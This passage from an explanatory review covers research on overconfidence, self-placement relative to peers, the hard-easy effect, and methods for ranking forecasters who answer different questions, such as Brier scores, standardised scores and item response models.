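| 2 | 2.75 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 4.25 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| No information | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

As the noise increases, the average person overestimates her score more but places herself closer to the middle. In the last row her signal contains no information, and such a signal leaves beliefs unchanged (Baley and Veldkamp, 2022, *Bayesian Learning*), so she still thinks she is average. Moore and Healy's participants were in this position before each hard quiz, when they greatly overestimated their coming scores but expected the other person to do about as well. The baseball fans who guessed people's weights from photographs also greatly overestimated themselves but did not underplace themselves, as we'd expect if they had little idea how close their guesses were.

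The first row is more surprising, because learning her exact score makes Marta's placement worse. She can no longer attribute part of the shortfall to a misleading impression, so she blames herself for more of it. This fits Moore and Small's finding that accurate information about people's own performance strengthened both errors in placement. Moore and Healy's results partly fit too. After participants marked their quizzes, the deficit they expected on hard quizzes grew from 1.45 points to more than 1.6, but the lead they expected on easy quizzes barely changed, perhaps because they already had a good idea of their scores.

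Even long experience of a task might not help. Moore and Healy note that beginner drivers think they are worse than average, while experienced drivers think they are better. A driver who has gone twenty years without a crash knows her record exactly, but she doesn't know whether she is a good driver or whether most people rarely crash. Someone who has never managed to juggle three balls knows she can't juggle, but learns little from this about how many other people can't. Neither can separate $S$ from $L$ without evidence about other people, however much evidence she has about her own performance.

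The formulas also complicate Moore and Healy's argument that overprecision reduces the other two errors. Suppose Marta trusts her impression too much and treats $v_E$ as 0.5 when it is really 2. If the average person does this on the hard quiz, her overestimation falls from 0.75 to 0.23, but her underplacement rises to 0.92. If she is instead too sure that people differ little from one another, and treats $v_L$ as 0.5, her overestimation rises to 0.92 and her underplacement falls to 0.23. Each kind of overprecision therefore reduces one error and increases the other. Moore and Healy tie misplacement to the precision of beliefs about others, but a person who is overprecise only about herself should place herself less accurately.

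### What the model takes for granted

Moore and Healy's explanation requires people to follow Bayes's rule only roughly. Their estimates must fall between what they expected and what they observed, and they must revise their estimates of themselves more than their estimates of others. The explanation depends more on several other assumptions.

The model assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the quiz and that nobody expects to be better than anyone else. Moore and Healy say the second assumption isn't strictly necessary, which is true for the difference between easy and hard tasks but not for the reversal. If each person starts by thinking she is one point better than others, the average person expects a lead of 1.5 points after the easy quiz and zero after the hard one. The difference between the quizzes is still 1.5 points, but the average person no longer underplaces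 herself on the hard one. If people start with different beliefs about difficulty, the group's errors depend on the average of those beliefs. A quiz is "hard" in the model only if it is harder than people expected, so a group that correctly expects a score of 2 on the hard quiz makes no error on average.

Researchers can test the assumption that people start from the same beliefs. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias*, worked out which patterns of self-placement are possible if people update by Bayes's rule from such a common prior and report truthfully. The judgements of 1,016 people did not fit these patterns, so at least one of the assumptions failed for them. Moore and Healy acknowledge that their theory leaves out motives, such as a wish to look good.

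The assumption of normal distributions matters less than it seems to, but the model does need some restriction on the shape of people's beliefs. Chambers and Healy's *Updating Toward the Signal* shows that without one, a person's estimate needn't fall between what she expected and what she observed. Suppose Marta knows that on half of all quizzes everyone gets one question right, and on the other half everyone gets nine, so she expects 5 on average. If her impression is that she got 3, she will conclude that the quiz was a hard one and estimate her score at almost exactly 1. The model needs her estimate to fall between 3 and 5.

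Chambers and Healy prove that overshooting can't happen if the prior and the errors have symmetric, single-peaked distributions and the errors are independent of the true value. Vaeth adds that under these conditions the average estimate lies between the truth and what people expected, which is enough for the model to predict overestimation on hard quizzes. He also shows that estimates move closer to the prior as impressions get noisier for many distributions besides the normal.

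In the model, a score measures one kind of skill, and everyone agrees on what that skill is. This is reasonable for a quiz with an answer key but less so for driving, where Marta may value caution and her colleague quick reactions. Each can correctly think she is the better driver by her own standard, so a majority can put themselves above average without misjudging how hard driving is. Even on a quiz, people may know different subjects. The more their knowledge differs, the larger $v_L$ is, and the less Marta can infer from a bad result about how others did. Raising $v_L$ from 2 to 6 doubles her underplacement on the hard quiz to 1.5 points.

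In the model, one person's deviation also gives no information about another's. But colleagues who trained together and read the same papers may share mistakes as well as knowledge. If their deviations have a correlation of 0.5, Marta should expect a colleague's score to deviate half as much as her own, which halves her underplacement.

Finally, the model requires impressions to be right on average. The people who took Li, Hale and Moore's test with blurred pictures got 5.6 right on average, but thought they had got 2.4 and others 3.9. No choice of variances can produce those averages from accurate impressions. If people had expected less than 2.4 beforehand, they should have rated others below themselves. If they had expected more, they should have estimated their own scores above 2.4 too, since the true score was 5.6. The task must have felt harder than it was, and the model doesn't explain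 why.

### Four experiments with gambles

Grieco and Hogarth (2008), in *Overconfidence in absolute and relative performance*, tested the model on students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. Each student answered 20 general-knowledge and logic questions, then estimated how many they had got right. Each question had two possible answers in the easy version and five in the hard one.

Grieco and Hogarth had students bet on their rank rather than relying on what they said about it. A student chose between a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning and one whose chance of winning equalled her percentile in the group. If she thought she was above the median, she should have preferred to bet on her percentile. Each student made six such choices, so an average of three bets on percentiles suggests that a group placed itself correctly. In most of the experiments, the students then learned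 their scores and chose again.

| Experiment | Error in estimated own score (hard / easy) | Bets on percentile, first set (hard / easy) | Bets on percentile, second set (hard / easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.40 / −1.85 | 3.16 / 2.63 | 1.72 / 3.78 |
| 2, own percentile | +3.00 / −1.44 | 2.93 / 3.06 | 2.60 / 3.13 |
| 2, someone else's percentile | +4.31 / −2.46 | 3.31 / 2.69 | 3.08 / 3.46 |
| 3 | +3.56 / −2.50 | 3.26 / 3.00 | 2.11 / 3.62 |
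| 4 | +1.77 / −1.70 | 1.20 / 1.59 | 1.10 / 2.85 |

The model predicted students' estimates of their own scores well. In every experiment, students overestimated their scores on the hard version and underestimated them on the easy one. The model predicted placement less well. In the first experiment, the students had taken the quiz before betting, so the model predicted that those with the hard version would avoid betting on their percentile and those with the easy version would favour it. Neither group differed reliably from three. Grieco and Hogarth suggest that people may find it easier to assume they are average than to work out how others did.

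However, the model doesn't predict much misplacement here either. The two groups' actual scores were more than five questions apart, but their estimates of their own scores differed by only 0.9 of a question, so they had little idea how they had done. If the groups began with the same expectations, then under the formulas their expected leads can't differ by more than those estimates do. A difference of less than one question in 20 would be hard to detect from six bets each by 52 students. Once the students learned their scores, the predicted pattern appeared clearly. Those who had taken the hard version bet on their percentile less often, and those who had taken the easy version bet on it more often.

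In the second experiment, the students first bet before taking the quiz. The model predicts no misplacement at that point, and there was none. They bet again after the quiz, without knowing their scores. Among students who bet on their own percentile, the bets moved in the predicted directions, but the changes were too small to rule out chance.

The other students were betting on the percentile of a randomly chosen participant, which averages 50 however hard the quiz is, so they had no reason to change their bets. But those who took the easy version raised theirs from 2.69 to 3.46, as though an easy quiz improved everybody's rank. This is the clearest failure of the model in the four experiments, although that group had only 13 students.

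The third experiment replaced the 50% chance with a chance equal to the student's actual percentile, without telling her that it was hers. On both hard and easy quizzes, most students in the top half preferred the known chance, and most in the bottom half preferred to bet on their percentile. The better students were therefore underplacing themselves and the weaker ones overplacing themselves. The model predicts this, since a noisy impression pulls each person's estimate of her rank towards the middle. But the same would happen if everyone assumed she was average, as Grieco and Hogarth suggest people do.

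In the fourth experiment, the students ranked four options, including a sure €0.75 and a gamble with wholly unknown odds. Their rankings implied strong underplacement after both versions of the quiz, which the model can't explain. Yet when Grieco and Hogarth asked them directly, 73% said their skill was similar to others', and on average they put themselves at the 47th percentile. They may have disliked betting on unknown odds more than they doubted their rank. If so, caution about gambling could also have made self-placement look lower than it was in the other experiments, hiding some overplacement on the easy quizzes.

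## Is the reversal a fault of judgement or a product of how it is measured?

If a dislike of unknown odds can look like doubt about one's rank, other features of an experiment may mislead researchers too. Psychologists disagree about whether the reversal comes from the way people think, or from the wording of the questions and the way researchers sort the answers. Two economists have argued that most people can rate themselves above average, or below it, without anyone making a mistake. The answer matters to surveyors because they can reword a confusing question much more easily than they can change how people think.

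### Thinking mainly about oneself

Kruger thought people rated themselves below average at juggling because they considered their own poor juggling and gave little thought to everyone else's. Psychologists call this egocentric weighting. It makes people too modest about hard tasks, so it isn't vanity.

Suppose someone knows exactly how everybody did on a quiz, but gives other people's performance only half the weight of her own when she compares the two. On an easy quiz, everyone scores four points more than usual. She counts +4 for herself and subtracts only 2 for the others, so she feels two points ahead. On a hard quiz, everyone scores four points less than usual, and she feels two points behind. In Moore and Healy's model, people misplace themselves because they know too little about others, whereas she knows how the others did but gives it too little weight.

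The same habit should affect predictions about events in people's lives. *Egocentrism, Event Frequency, and Comparative Optimism* (Chambers, Windschitl and Suls, 2003) reports three studies that asked people, for example, how likely they were to become wealthy compared with the average person. Someone who thinks mainly about her own chances will say she is more likely than average to experience a common event and less likely to experience a rare one. This makes her too optimistic about common good events and rare bad ones, and too pessimistic about rare good events and common bad ones. Chambers and colleagues found pessimism where they expected it, which wishful thinking can't explain. Chambers and Windschitl conclude in their review that people can misjudge how they compare with others without any wish to feel superior.

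Egocentric weighting probably doesn't explain all of the optimism, though. Harris, Griffin and Murray analysed seven samples totalling 1,436 people and found that people were less optimistic about risks they thought were common, as egocentric weighting implies. But nearly everyone remained at least somewhat optimistic about nearly every event.

The effect of frequency can even change direction with the wording of the question. According to *Perceived event frequency and the optimistic bias*, people who compared their own risk directly with a peer's were less optimistic about misfortunes they thought were common than about rare ones, while people who rated the two risks separately were more optimistic about the common ones. Separate ratings may show this pattern because people assume their own risk is a certain fraction lower than a peer's. If they take off a quarter, they will rate their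 own risk at 3% and a peer's at 4% for a rare misfortune, but at 30% and 40% for a common one, so the gap grows from 1 percentage point to 10.

Supporters of egocentric weighting also rely on path analysis, a statistical method that estimates how strongly people's separate ratings of themselves and of others predict their direct comparisons. If people weighed both fairly, the two ratings should predict the comparisons equally strongly, in opposite directions. In data from an earlier quiz that Moore reanalysed, the weights were 0.45 for oneself and −0.29 for others. He points out that the smaller weight for others could arise even if people took others fully into account. Everyone was estimating the same group average, so sensible estimates would differ little from person to person, and a rating that barely varies can't predict much.

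### Answering "how good?" when asked "how much better?"

Moore proposed a simpler explanation, conflation, in which people confuse doing well with doing better than others. It should be worst on verbal scales, which leave people to decide what each rating means. Someone who got nine out of ten may feel she deserves a high rating, even if everyone else got nine too. Asking for a percentile leaves less room for this confusion.

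Moore tested the idea in four experiments, which the table summarises. On the verbal scales, 4 meant "average" or "same".

| Experiment | Who was compared | Rating in words (easy / hard) | Answer in numbers (easy / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (139 people) | Oneself with the group | 4.96 / 3.30 | Percentile: 58.8 / 39.7 |
| 2 (64 people) | Ten quiz-takers with their group | 4.50 / 3.74 | Percentile: 42.5 / 39.1 |
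| 3 (66 people) | Two quiz-takers with each other | 4.14 / 3.91 | Not asked |
| 4 (114 people) | Two quiz-takers with each other | 4.27 / 3.96 | Seven-point scale: 4.03 / 3.97 |

In the first experiment, students took a quiz and then received accurate feedback. A third of them learned their own score, a third learned their own score and those of ten other people, and the rest learned what percentage of people they had beaten. The difficulty of the quiz accounted for 29% of the variation in verbal ratings but only 14% of the variation in percentiles. It accounted for 17% of the variation in indirect comparisons, which Moore calculated by subtracting each student's estimate of an opponent's score from their estimate of their own. Direct comparisons were therefore more sensitive to difficulty than indirect ones only when students answered in words. These verbal ratings also correlated more strongly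 with students' actual scores (0.66) than with their actual percentiles (0.46), although students had been asked how they compared with others.

In the other three experiments, participants judged strangers instead of themselves and could see the strangers' scores, so they had no reason to favour anyone and nothing to guess. In the third and fourth experiments, the strangers had scored 8 and 9 on an easy quiz or 1 and 2 on a hard one. One person was a point better and the other a point worse, so the two ratings should have averaged 4. On the verbal scale, however, participants rated the people who had taken the easy quiz as better than each other on average, which is impossible.

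The fourth experiment is the cleanest test. Participants answered the same question on the same seven-point scale, once with labels from "much worse" to "much better" and once with labels from "3 points worse" to "3 points better". With numerical labels, answers for the easy and hard quizzes no longer differed reliably. Participants also rated how well each person had done, and the wording distorted these ratings less if they had used the numerical labels first.

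(The percentiles in the second experiment look too low, but they needn't be. Moore asked what percentage of the group had scored below each person. In a group of ten without ties, the right answers run from 0 to 90 and average 45, and ties lower the average further.)

Conflation explains only part of the reversal. It moved ratings by about 0.2 to 0.3 of a point in the last two experiments, whereas the easy and hard groups in the first experiment were 1.66 points apart. Those two groups' percentiles were still 19 points apart. Moore doesn't claim that conflation is the only cause, and he thinks his feedback about other people may have been too weak to correct the students' errors.

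### How sorting produces a hard-easy effect

Egocentric weighting and conflation concern placement, so they don't explain the hard-easy effect, which concerns people's confidence in their answers. Merkle argues in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* that this effect reveals nothing about people's judgement because it appears in almost any realistic experiment.

Suppose someone takes several tests. On each one, $d$ is the proportion of questions she gets right and $f$ is her average confidence, so her overconfidence is $f-d$. A hard-easy effect means that overconfidence falls as $d$ rises. In other words, the two have a negative covariance, a measure of whether quantities rise and fall together. Merkle expands it:

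$$\text{cov}(d, f-d) = \text{cov}(d,f) - \text{var}(d)$$

The result is negative whenever $\text{cov}(d,f) < \text{var}(d)$, that is, when each extra point of accuracy goes with less than one extra point of confidence. If someone's confidence is unrelated to the questions, $\text{cov}(d,f)$ is zero and she is certain to show the effect. Merkle's example is a student who finishes a 45-minute experiment in three minutes.

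Someone with perfect judgement will show the reversal too. Suppose she takes a series of ten-question tests, is 70% sure of every answer, and gets 70% right in the long run. Luck will typically move her score about 1.5 either side of seven. She will then look about 15 percentage points overconfident on an unlucky test and underconfident by the same amount on a lucky one, although her judgement is the same on both.

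Most people fall between these extremes, so Merkle also considers someone who knows the true chance $t$ that each answer is right but makes random errors when she reports it. The effect then appears as long as

$$\sigma^2 < E[t(1-t)]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of her errors and the right-hand side is the average amount of luck in a single answer. If the chances range evenly from 50% to 100%, the right-hand side is 0.167. Estimates of $\sigma^2$ from real experiments run from about 0.015 to 0.03. To escape the effect, people would have to be nearly certain about every question, and there would be little point in asking how confident they were.

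The size of the effect can still be informative. Merkle's tests draw their questions from a single pool, so they differ in difficulty only by luck, and luck matters less on longer tests. The typical difference falls from about 15 percentage points with ten questions to 1.5 with 1,000. Moore and Healy's averages each cover 82 people taking six quizzes, so luck should mostly cancel out, yet the averages still show the effect.

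Researchers can produce a much larger effect by deciding which questions were hard after seeing how people did. Suppose a group of forecasters gives each of 20 events an 80% chance, and 16 happen, so the group is perfectly calibrated. A researcher then calls the four questions that everyone got wrong "hard" and the other 16 "easy". The forecasters now look overconfident on the hard questions, where they were 80% confident and never right, and underconfident on the easy ones, where they were always right. Recruiting more forecasters wouldn't help, because one surprising event makes them all wrong. To avoid this, the researcher would have to sort the questions by something she knew beforehand, such as how far away each deadline was.

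Quiz writers can cause a similar problem through their choice of questions. A quiz-taker asked whether Rome or New York is farther north may pick New York because its winters are colder, but the answer is Rome. The colder city is farther north in most pairs, so she has good reason to be confident. If the writer likes surprising answers and includes many exceptions, the quiz-taker will look overconfident. Merkle cites Gigerenzer and colleagues (1991), who showed that biased selection of questions can create a hard-easy effect. In their experiments, people estimated fairly accurately how many questions they had got right on a whole test, even though their confidence in individual answers was a poor guide. This is another reason to ask Marta how many of her ten forecasts will prove right.

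### How most people can rightly feel above average

Merkle's result doesn't apply to placement, but *Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011) makes a similar argument that does. It shows that most people can rationally rate themselves above average on easy tasks and below average on hard ones. An earlier version, *Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007), gives an example with equal numbers of good, middling and bad drivers, whose chances of having an accident over some period are zero, 40% and 80% respectively. No driver knows at first which kind she is. By the end of the period, 60% of them have had no accident, and each of these should put her chance of being in the best third at 56%.

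The same reasoning works for hard tasks. Suppose 100 people take a test, and each learns only whether she passed. Everyone knows how many people in each half of the group pass.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Top half who pass | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Bottom half who pass | 30 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Chance of being in the top half after passing | 50/80 = 62.5% | 20/20 = 100% |
| Chance of being in the top half after failing | 0/20 = 0% | 30/80 = 37.5% |
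| People who think they are probably in the top half | 80 | 20 |
| Average stated chance | 50% | 50% |

After the easy test, 80 of the 100 people rightly think they are probably in the top half, and after the hard test, 80 rightly think they are probably in the bottom half. A researcher who asked only whether they were above average would find the usual reversal, although nobody had made a mistake. The reversal arises because passing an easy test or failing a hard one gives people only weak evidence about where they stand. If they all knew their exact rank, no more than 50 could think they were in the top half.

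A rational group can look only so confident. If a share $x$ of the group each think they have at least a chance $q$ of being in the top $y$, then $qx$ can't exceed $y$. The easy test reaches this limit, because 80% of people each have a 62.5% chance of being in the top half, and $0.8 \times 0.625 = 0.5$. In Svenson's 1981 survey, 82.5% of the American drivers put themselves in the top 30%. If they meant that they had at least an even chance of being there, at most 60% of the American drivers could rationally have thought so. The Swedish drivers' answers about safety stayed within the limits.

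### Testing the average before the outcomes are known

The average chance in the table is 50% for both tests because exactly half the people are in the top half. So a surveyor can check a group's stated chances as soon as its answers are in, just as she can check its percentiles.

Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, ran this test on 74 students who were about to take an easy quiz. The payment scheme rewarded students most for stating their true beliefs, although a rounding rule could have raised their average stated chance of finishing in the top half to almost 52%. The actual average was 67.2%. After a five-question practice quiz, students who had got every question right gave themselves a 71% chance of finishing in the top half, and 71% of them did. Students who had got three or four right were almost as confident,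 but only about 40% of them did. This result leaves some doubt, because people may enjoy betting on themselves, and overstating one's chance by 30 points cost less than 54 cents on average.

In another experiment, Benoît and colleagues offered 129 people a choice between a random draw for $10 and the same prize for doing well on a quiz. When the draw offered an even chance, 74% preferred to bet on finishing in the top half of the quiz. That is consistent with rational beliefs, though earlier researchers took such majorities for overconfidence. More than a fifth of these people switched to the draw when it offered a 60% chance, so they weren't very sure of their rank. About 52% bet on finishing in the top 30% rather than take an even chance, and rational beliefs would allow up to 60% to do so. But only a third of those who made this bet succeeded, when at least half should have. This error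 was visible only in the quiz results, and a survey about distant events would have to wait decades for its outcomes.

The check on the average also assumes that people know how hard their task is. Suppose the 100 people in the earlier example don't know which test they are taking, and think the easy and hard versions equally likely. Across one test of each kind, there are 100 passes, 70 of them by people in the top half. Someone who passes should therefore give herself a 70% chance of being in the top half, and someone who fails should give herself 30%. If the test is the easy one, 80 people say 70% and 20 say 30%, for an average of 62%. If it is the hard one, the average is 38%. Nobody has reasoned badly, but the group's average is too high on the easy test and too low on the hard one, and these errors cancel out only across the two tests.

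An average of 38% in a survey of AI researchers would therefore show that they had underplaced themselves, but not whether they had reasoned badly or had all met questions harder than they expected. For this reason, Benoît and colleagues limit their conclusion to people who understand well what kind of quiz they are taking. They list two other studies that found overplacement with valid tests and two, including Moore and Healy's, that didn't.

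Small groups can also miss 50% by luck. In an example from the 2007 paper, the more skilled of two firms always passes a test, while the other passes half the time. Neither sees the other's result, so when both pass, each rightly gives itself a two-thirds chance of being the more skilled.

Asking for a percentile makes the test less reliable, because people can summarise their uncertainty as a single number in several ways. Benoît and Dubra describe someone who is unsure of her reaction time. If the population is divided into tenths from slowest to fastest, her average estimate puts her in the sixth, her median estimate in the seventh and her most likely time in the eighth. After the easy test above, the 80 people who passed might name the 75th percentile, the middle of the half they are probably in, and the 20 who failed might name the 25th. The average would be 65, even though every person's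 belief was correct. An average of 65 proves overplacement only if people reported the average of the places they thought possible.

Verbal ratings can't support the test at all. In another of Benoît and Dubra's examples, two drummers agree that timing is all that matters and that one keeps time much better than the other. On a scale from −5 to 5, the better one rates himself +4 and the other rates herself −2. Their average is +1 even though they don't disagree about anything.

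### What should happen when the wording changes

Suppose AI researchers answer forecasting questions they know are hard, and most then say they are worse than average at forecasting. The explanations lead to different predictions about how these self-ratings would change if the surveyor reworded the question that asks for them.

| New wording | If egocentric weighting is the cause | If conflation is the cause | If people reason well from coarse evidence |
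|---|---|---|---|
| A percentile instead of a verbal rating | Little change | Underplacement shrinks | Depends on how people choose a percentile |
| Separate estimates of one's own score and a colleague's | Underplacement shrinks, since people have to consider the colleague | Underplacement shrinks, but no more than with a percentile | The two estimates are equal on average |
| The chance of being in the top half | The average stays below 50% | The average moves towards 50% | The average is 50% |

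Merkle's argument implies nothing about these changes, because it concerns people's confidence in their answers. For such confidence, the apparent error should depend on whether the surveyor sorted the questions before or after seeing the outcomes.

People do rate themselves differently when the wording changes. After their first experiment, Grieco and Hogarth asked students to compare their skill with that of their peers, and 76% chose "similar to others" from five verbal options. When the students estimated their percentile in numbers, their answers implied an average 58% chance of winning bets tied to that percentile, so on average they placed themselves somewhat above the middle. But these figures combine students who took quizzes of different difficulty, so they can't show which explanation is right.

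Egocentric weighting and conflation could also distort opinion placement. A researcher who expects HLMI in 2035 may feel this is early, and so say her date is earlier than the typical colleague's without considering what that colleague expects. These experiments didn't ask people to compare opinions, so this is only a prediction. If it is correct, she should make a smaller error when the surveyor asks her separately for her own date and the typical colleague's.

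## Do forecasters know how they rank, and how can the claim be checked?

A forecaster's claim to be more accurate than most of her peers can eventually be checked, however the surveyor words the question. Marta's claim to beat 60% of her colleagues will be easy to check because they all answered the same ten questions. Such claims are harder to check in forecasting tournaments, where people usually choose which questions to answer. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited volunteers to forecast world events, asked them 344 questions over three years. The average forecaster answered 65, according to Moore, Swift and colleagues in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*.

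### When the better forecaster has the worse score

Suppose an event has a true chance $p$ of happening and a forecaster gives it a probability $f$. In the long run, her Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) averages

$$(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is her own error. The second comes from the event's uncertainty, which she can't reduce however good she is. This second term is 0.25 for a coin toss and almost zero for a near-certainty.

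Marta forecasts only events with a 60% chance of happening, and she gives each one a probability of 60%. Her colleague Tom forecasts only events with a 95% chance of happening, and he gives each one 80%.

| | Marta, hard questions | Tom, easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of each event | 60% | 95% |
| Forecast | 60% | 80% |
| Long-run Brier score | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Median forecaster's forecast | 80% | 90% |
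| Median forecaster's long-run score | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Difference from the median forecaster | −0.04 | +0.02 |

Marta's score is more than three times as high as Tom's, even though she couldn't have done better and he was off by 15 points every time.

Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, compare ranking forecasters who answered different questions to ranking two weather forecasters when one forecasts rain in Seattle and the other in Phoenix. They add that timing matters too, since tomorrow's rain is easier to forecast than next week's. When they tried to predict forecasts they had set aside from the Good Judgment Project, knowing only the question explained around 15% of the variation in the probability people gave to the true outcome, while knowing only the forecaster explained about 5%. A raw score may therefore depend more on the questions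 a forecaster answered than on her skill.

### Scoring against the median

The simplest remedy is to compare each forecaster with others who answered the same question, as in the last row of the table. Marta beats the median forecaster by 0.04 and Tom trails by 0.02, which puts them in the right order. The Social Science Prediction Platform's public leaderboard, *Top Forecasters* (2025), includes a similar measure, on which a negative value means better-than-average predictions.

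Researchers often go a step further and divide by the spread of scores on the question. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, define the standardised score as

$$z = \frac{b - \bar{b}}{s}$$

where $b$ is the forecaster's Brier score on a question, $\bar{b}$ is the average among her peers and $s$ is the standard deviation of their scores. A lead of 0.04 then counts for more on a question where everybody scored about the same.

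Relative scores depend on who else answered. If the hard questions attracted the weakest forecasters, Marta's lead over the median is less impressive than it looks. Scores also depend on how a tournament treats skipped questions. In the Good Judgment Project, anyone working alone who skipped a question received the median score of their group. This rule gave people a reason to answer only when they expected to beat the median, so choosing to answer was partly a judgment about their skill relative to the group. The rule also pulled people who skipped many questions towards the middle of the leaderboard. For example, someone who beats the median by 0.05 on ten questions out of 100 and skips the rest has an average lead of 0.005, which ranks her below someone who beats it by 0.01 on all 100.

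Timing is harder to account for. Someone who forecasts the day before a deadline knows more than someone who forecast three months earlier. To adjust for this, the tournament scored every day a question was open and filled in the median for days before a person's first forecast. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* argues that existing measures usually don't capture timing as intended.

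### Estimating difficulty and skill together

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing students who sit different tests, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the skill of the people at the same time. Merkle and colleagues adapted it to probabilities. Leaving timing aside, their model is

$$y_{ij} = b_j + \lambda_j\theta_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the probability that forecaster $i$ gave to the outcome that occurred on question $j$. The model converts it to an unbounded scale, on which 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.5, 84% becomes 1 and 90% becomes 1.28. The question's easiness is $b_j$, the forecaster's skill is $\theta_i$ (with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and $\lambda_j$ measures how much skill helps on that question. The remainder, which these terms don't explain, is $e_{ij}$.

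Suppose $\lambda_j$ is 0.5 on two questions and the leftover term is zero. On the hard question, the average forecaster gives the true outcome 50%, so $b_j = 0$. Marta gives it 69%, which implies a skill of $0.5/0.5 = 1$. On the easy question, the average forecaster gives the true outcome 90%, so $b_j = 1.28$. Tom gives it 84%, which implies a skill of $(1-1.28)/0.5 = -0.56$. In the model, skill is normally distributed, so Marta is at about the 84th percentile and Tom is at about the 29th. In practice, researchers would need many questions to estimate either forecaster's skill.

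Researchers also need some people to answer questions from both sets. If a third forecaster answers one of Marta's questions and one of Tom's, her answers help to show which was harder. If nobody who answered Marta's questions also answered Tom's, low scores on Marta's could mean that the questions were hard or that the people answering them were bad at forecasting. Researchers could then tell which only by assuming something, such as that both groups were equally skilled on average.

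Merkle and colleagues fitted the full model, in which questions can become easier as their deadlines approach, to 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 questions. They then tested how well ten of a person's forecasts predicted that person's standing on 66 others. The average correlation was 0.48 for raw Brier scores, 0.59 for standardised ones and 0.73 for the model's estimates of skill. This overstates the model's advantage as a guide to accuracy, because each measure was used to predict the same measure on the other questions. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) reports a harder test of a related model, in which estimates of skill from three years of the tournament predicted people's Brier scores in the fourth year better than past Brier scores did.

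The choice of measure can change who ranks highest. Among the 241 forecasters, rankings by Merkle and colleagues' model and by average Brier score had a correlation of only 0.43. The model penalised confident mistakes lightly, so people who took risks and were often exactly right ranked higher under it, while more cautious people ranked higher under the Brier score. Someone could be in the top 40% by one measure and below average by the other. A surveyor who intends to check forecasters' claims about their rank should therefore say in advance which measure she will use.

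The model also assumes that whether people skip a question is unrelated to how well they would have done on it. This is doubtful in most tournaments, so Merkle and colleagues included only people who had answered almost every question. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that standardised scores may be more practical when people answer only a small share of the questions.

### What tournament forecasters know about themselves

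Few studies have directly tested whether forecasters know their rank. Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 20 papers on identifying skilled forecasters and found no published results on self-rated expertise in the recent tournament literature, so they analysed the Good Judgment Project's data themselves. Philip Tetlock's long-running study of political experts, published in 2005, provides an older comparison.

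| Study | Forecasters | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, Swift and colleagues | 2,860 volunteers | Calibration | 65.4% sure on average, right 63.3% of the time (a small effect, $d = 0.21$) |
| Same study, second year | 152,660 self-ratings | Rank, on expertise | Average placement 2.44 on a scale of fifths, where 3 is the middle |
| Atanasov and Himmelstein | 404 volunteers from the same project | Self-rated expertise against accuracy relative to peers | Correlation of 0.00 |
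| Tetlock | Political experts | Self-rated relevance of expertise against calibration | Correlation of 0.09, not statistically significant |

The volunteers were impressively well calibrated, given that the organisers had avoided events with a chance below 10% or above 90%. They did worst when they were most certain. They claimed complete certainty in 7.8% of forecasts, but only 84% of those came true.

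The same volunteers underplaced themselves. In the second year, they rated their expertise by choosing which fifth of the people answering a question they belonged to, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Their average answer was 2.44, or about the 39th percentile. So they were slightly too sure of their forecasts but thought they knew less than other people, which resembles what Moore and Healy found after hard quizzes. They underplaced themselves even though a leaderboard regularly showed them how they ranked on accuracy.

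This is weaker evidence than it looks about how forecasters rank their own skill. The volunteers ranked their expertise, not their accuracy, and people can reasonably think they know less about Greek politics than others but expect to forecast it just as well. The average also counts each forecast separately, so if the less expert volunteers updated their forecasts more often, it would fall below 3 even if everyone had ranked themselves correctly.

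The volunteers may also have been thinking about how good their competitors were, since over a quarter of the volunteers had doctorates. *Competitor ability sorting and overconfidence* (2025) sorted people into stronger and weaker groups and found that those in stronger groups were less optimistic about beating someone selected in the same way. They seemed to take into account that their opponent had been selected, but not to take enough account of their own selection. Participants in that experiment still generally overplaced themselves, and they weren't forecasters. But if the tournament volunteers reasoned similarly, they could have underplaced themselves even if the questions weren't hard.

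The correlation of 0.00 between self-ratings and accuracy is more informative about individuals. With 404 people, the true correlation is unlikely to be much above 0.1. Unreliable ratings don't explain the result, because people who rated themselves highly on one half of their questions did so on the other half too (the correlation was 0.97). Accuracy was also consistent enough to predict. Standardised scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.74, so anyone who knew each forecaster's true skill could have predicted measured accuracy with a correlation of about 0.86.

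However, this analysis tested whether people who generally rate themselves highly are more accurate, not whether the same person does better on the questions where she rates herself higher. Moore, Swift and colleagues used self-ratings on individual questions and found no strong relation to accuracy either, but they did not separate differences between people from differences between questions. The wording also changed from year to year, and only the second year's version called for a comparison with others.

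Forecasters show more insight in other ways. Their confidence and accuracy rose together as a question's deadline approached. Moore, Swift and colleagues suggest that people can compare what they know now with what they knew last month, whereas comparing themselves with others requires guessing what the others know. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a study by Bennett and Steyvers (2022) in which people who more often skipped questions with no correct answer had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.46. In their own analysis, Atanasov and Himmelstein found that people whose first forecasts were closer to 0% or 100% were slightly more accurate. Volunteers' probabilities therefore indicated their skill better than their opinions of their own expertise did.

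Of the people discussed here, only the sports fans in Li and colleagues' study estimated how accurate their forecasts were compared with others'. A score on ten games depends too much on luck to show whether any one fan knew her rank. This evidence also doesn't settle how well professional economic or financial forecasters know their own rank. They make similar forecasts repeatedly and may know their competitors' records, so they could place themselves better than volunteers do.

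### Should self-placement count as a weight?

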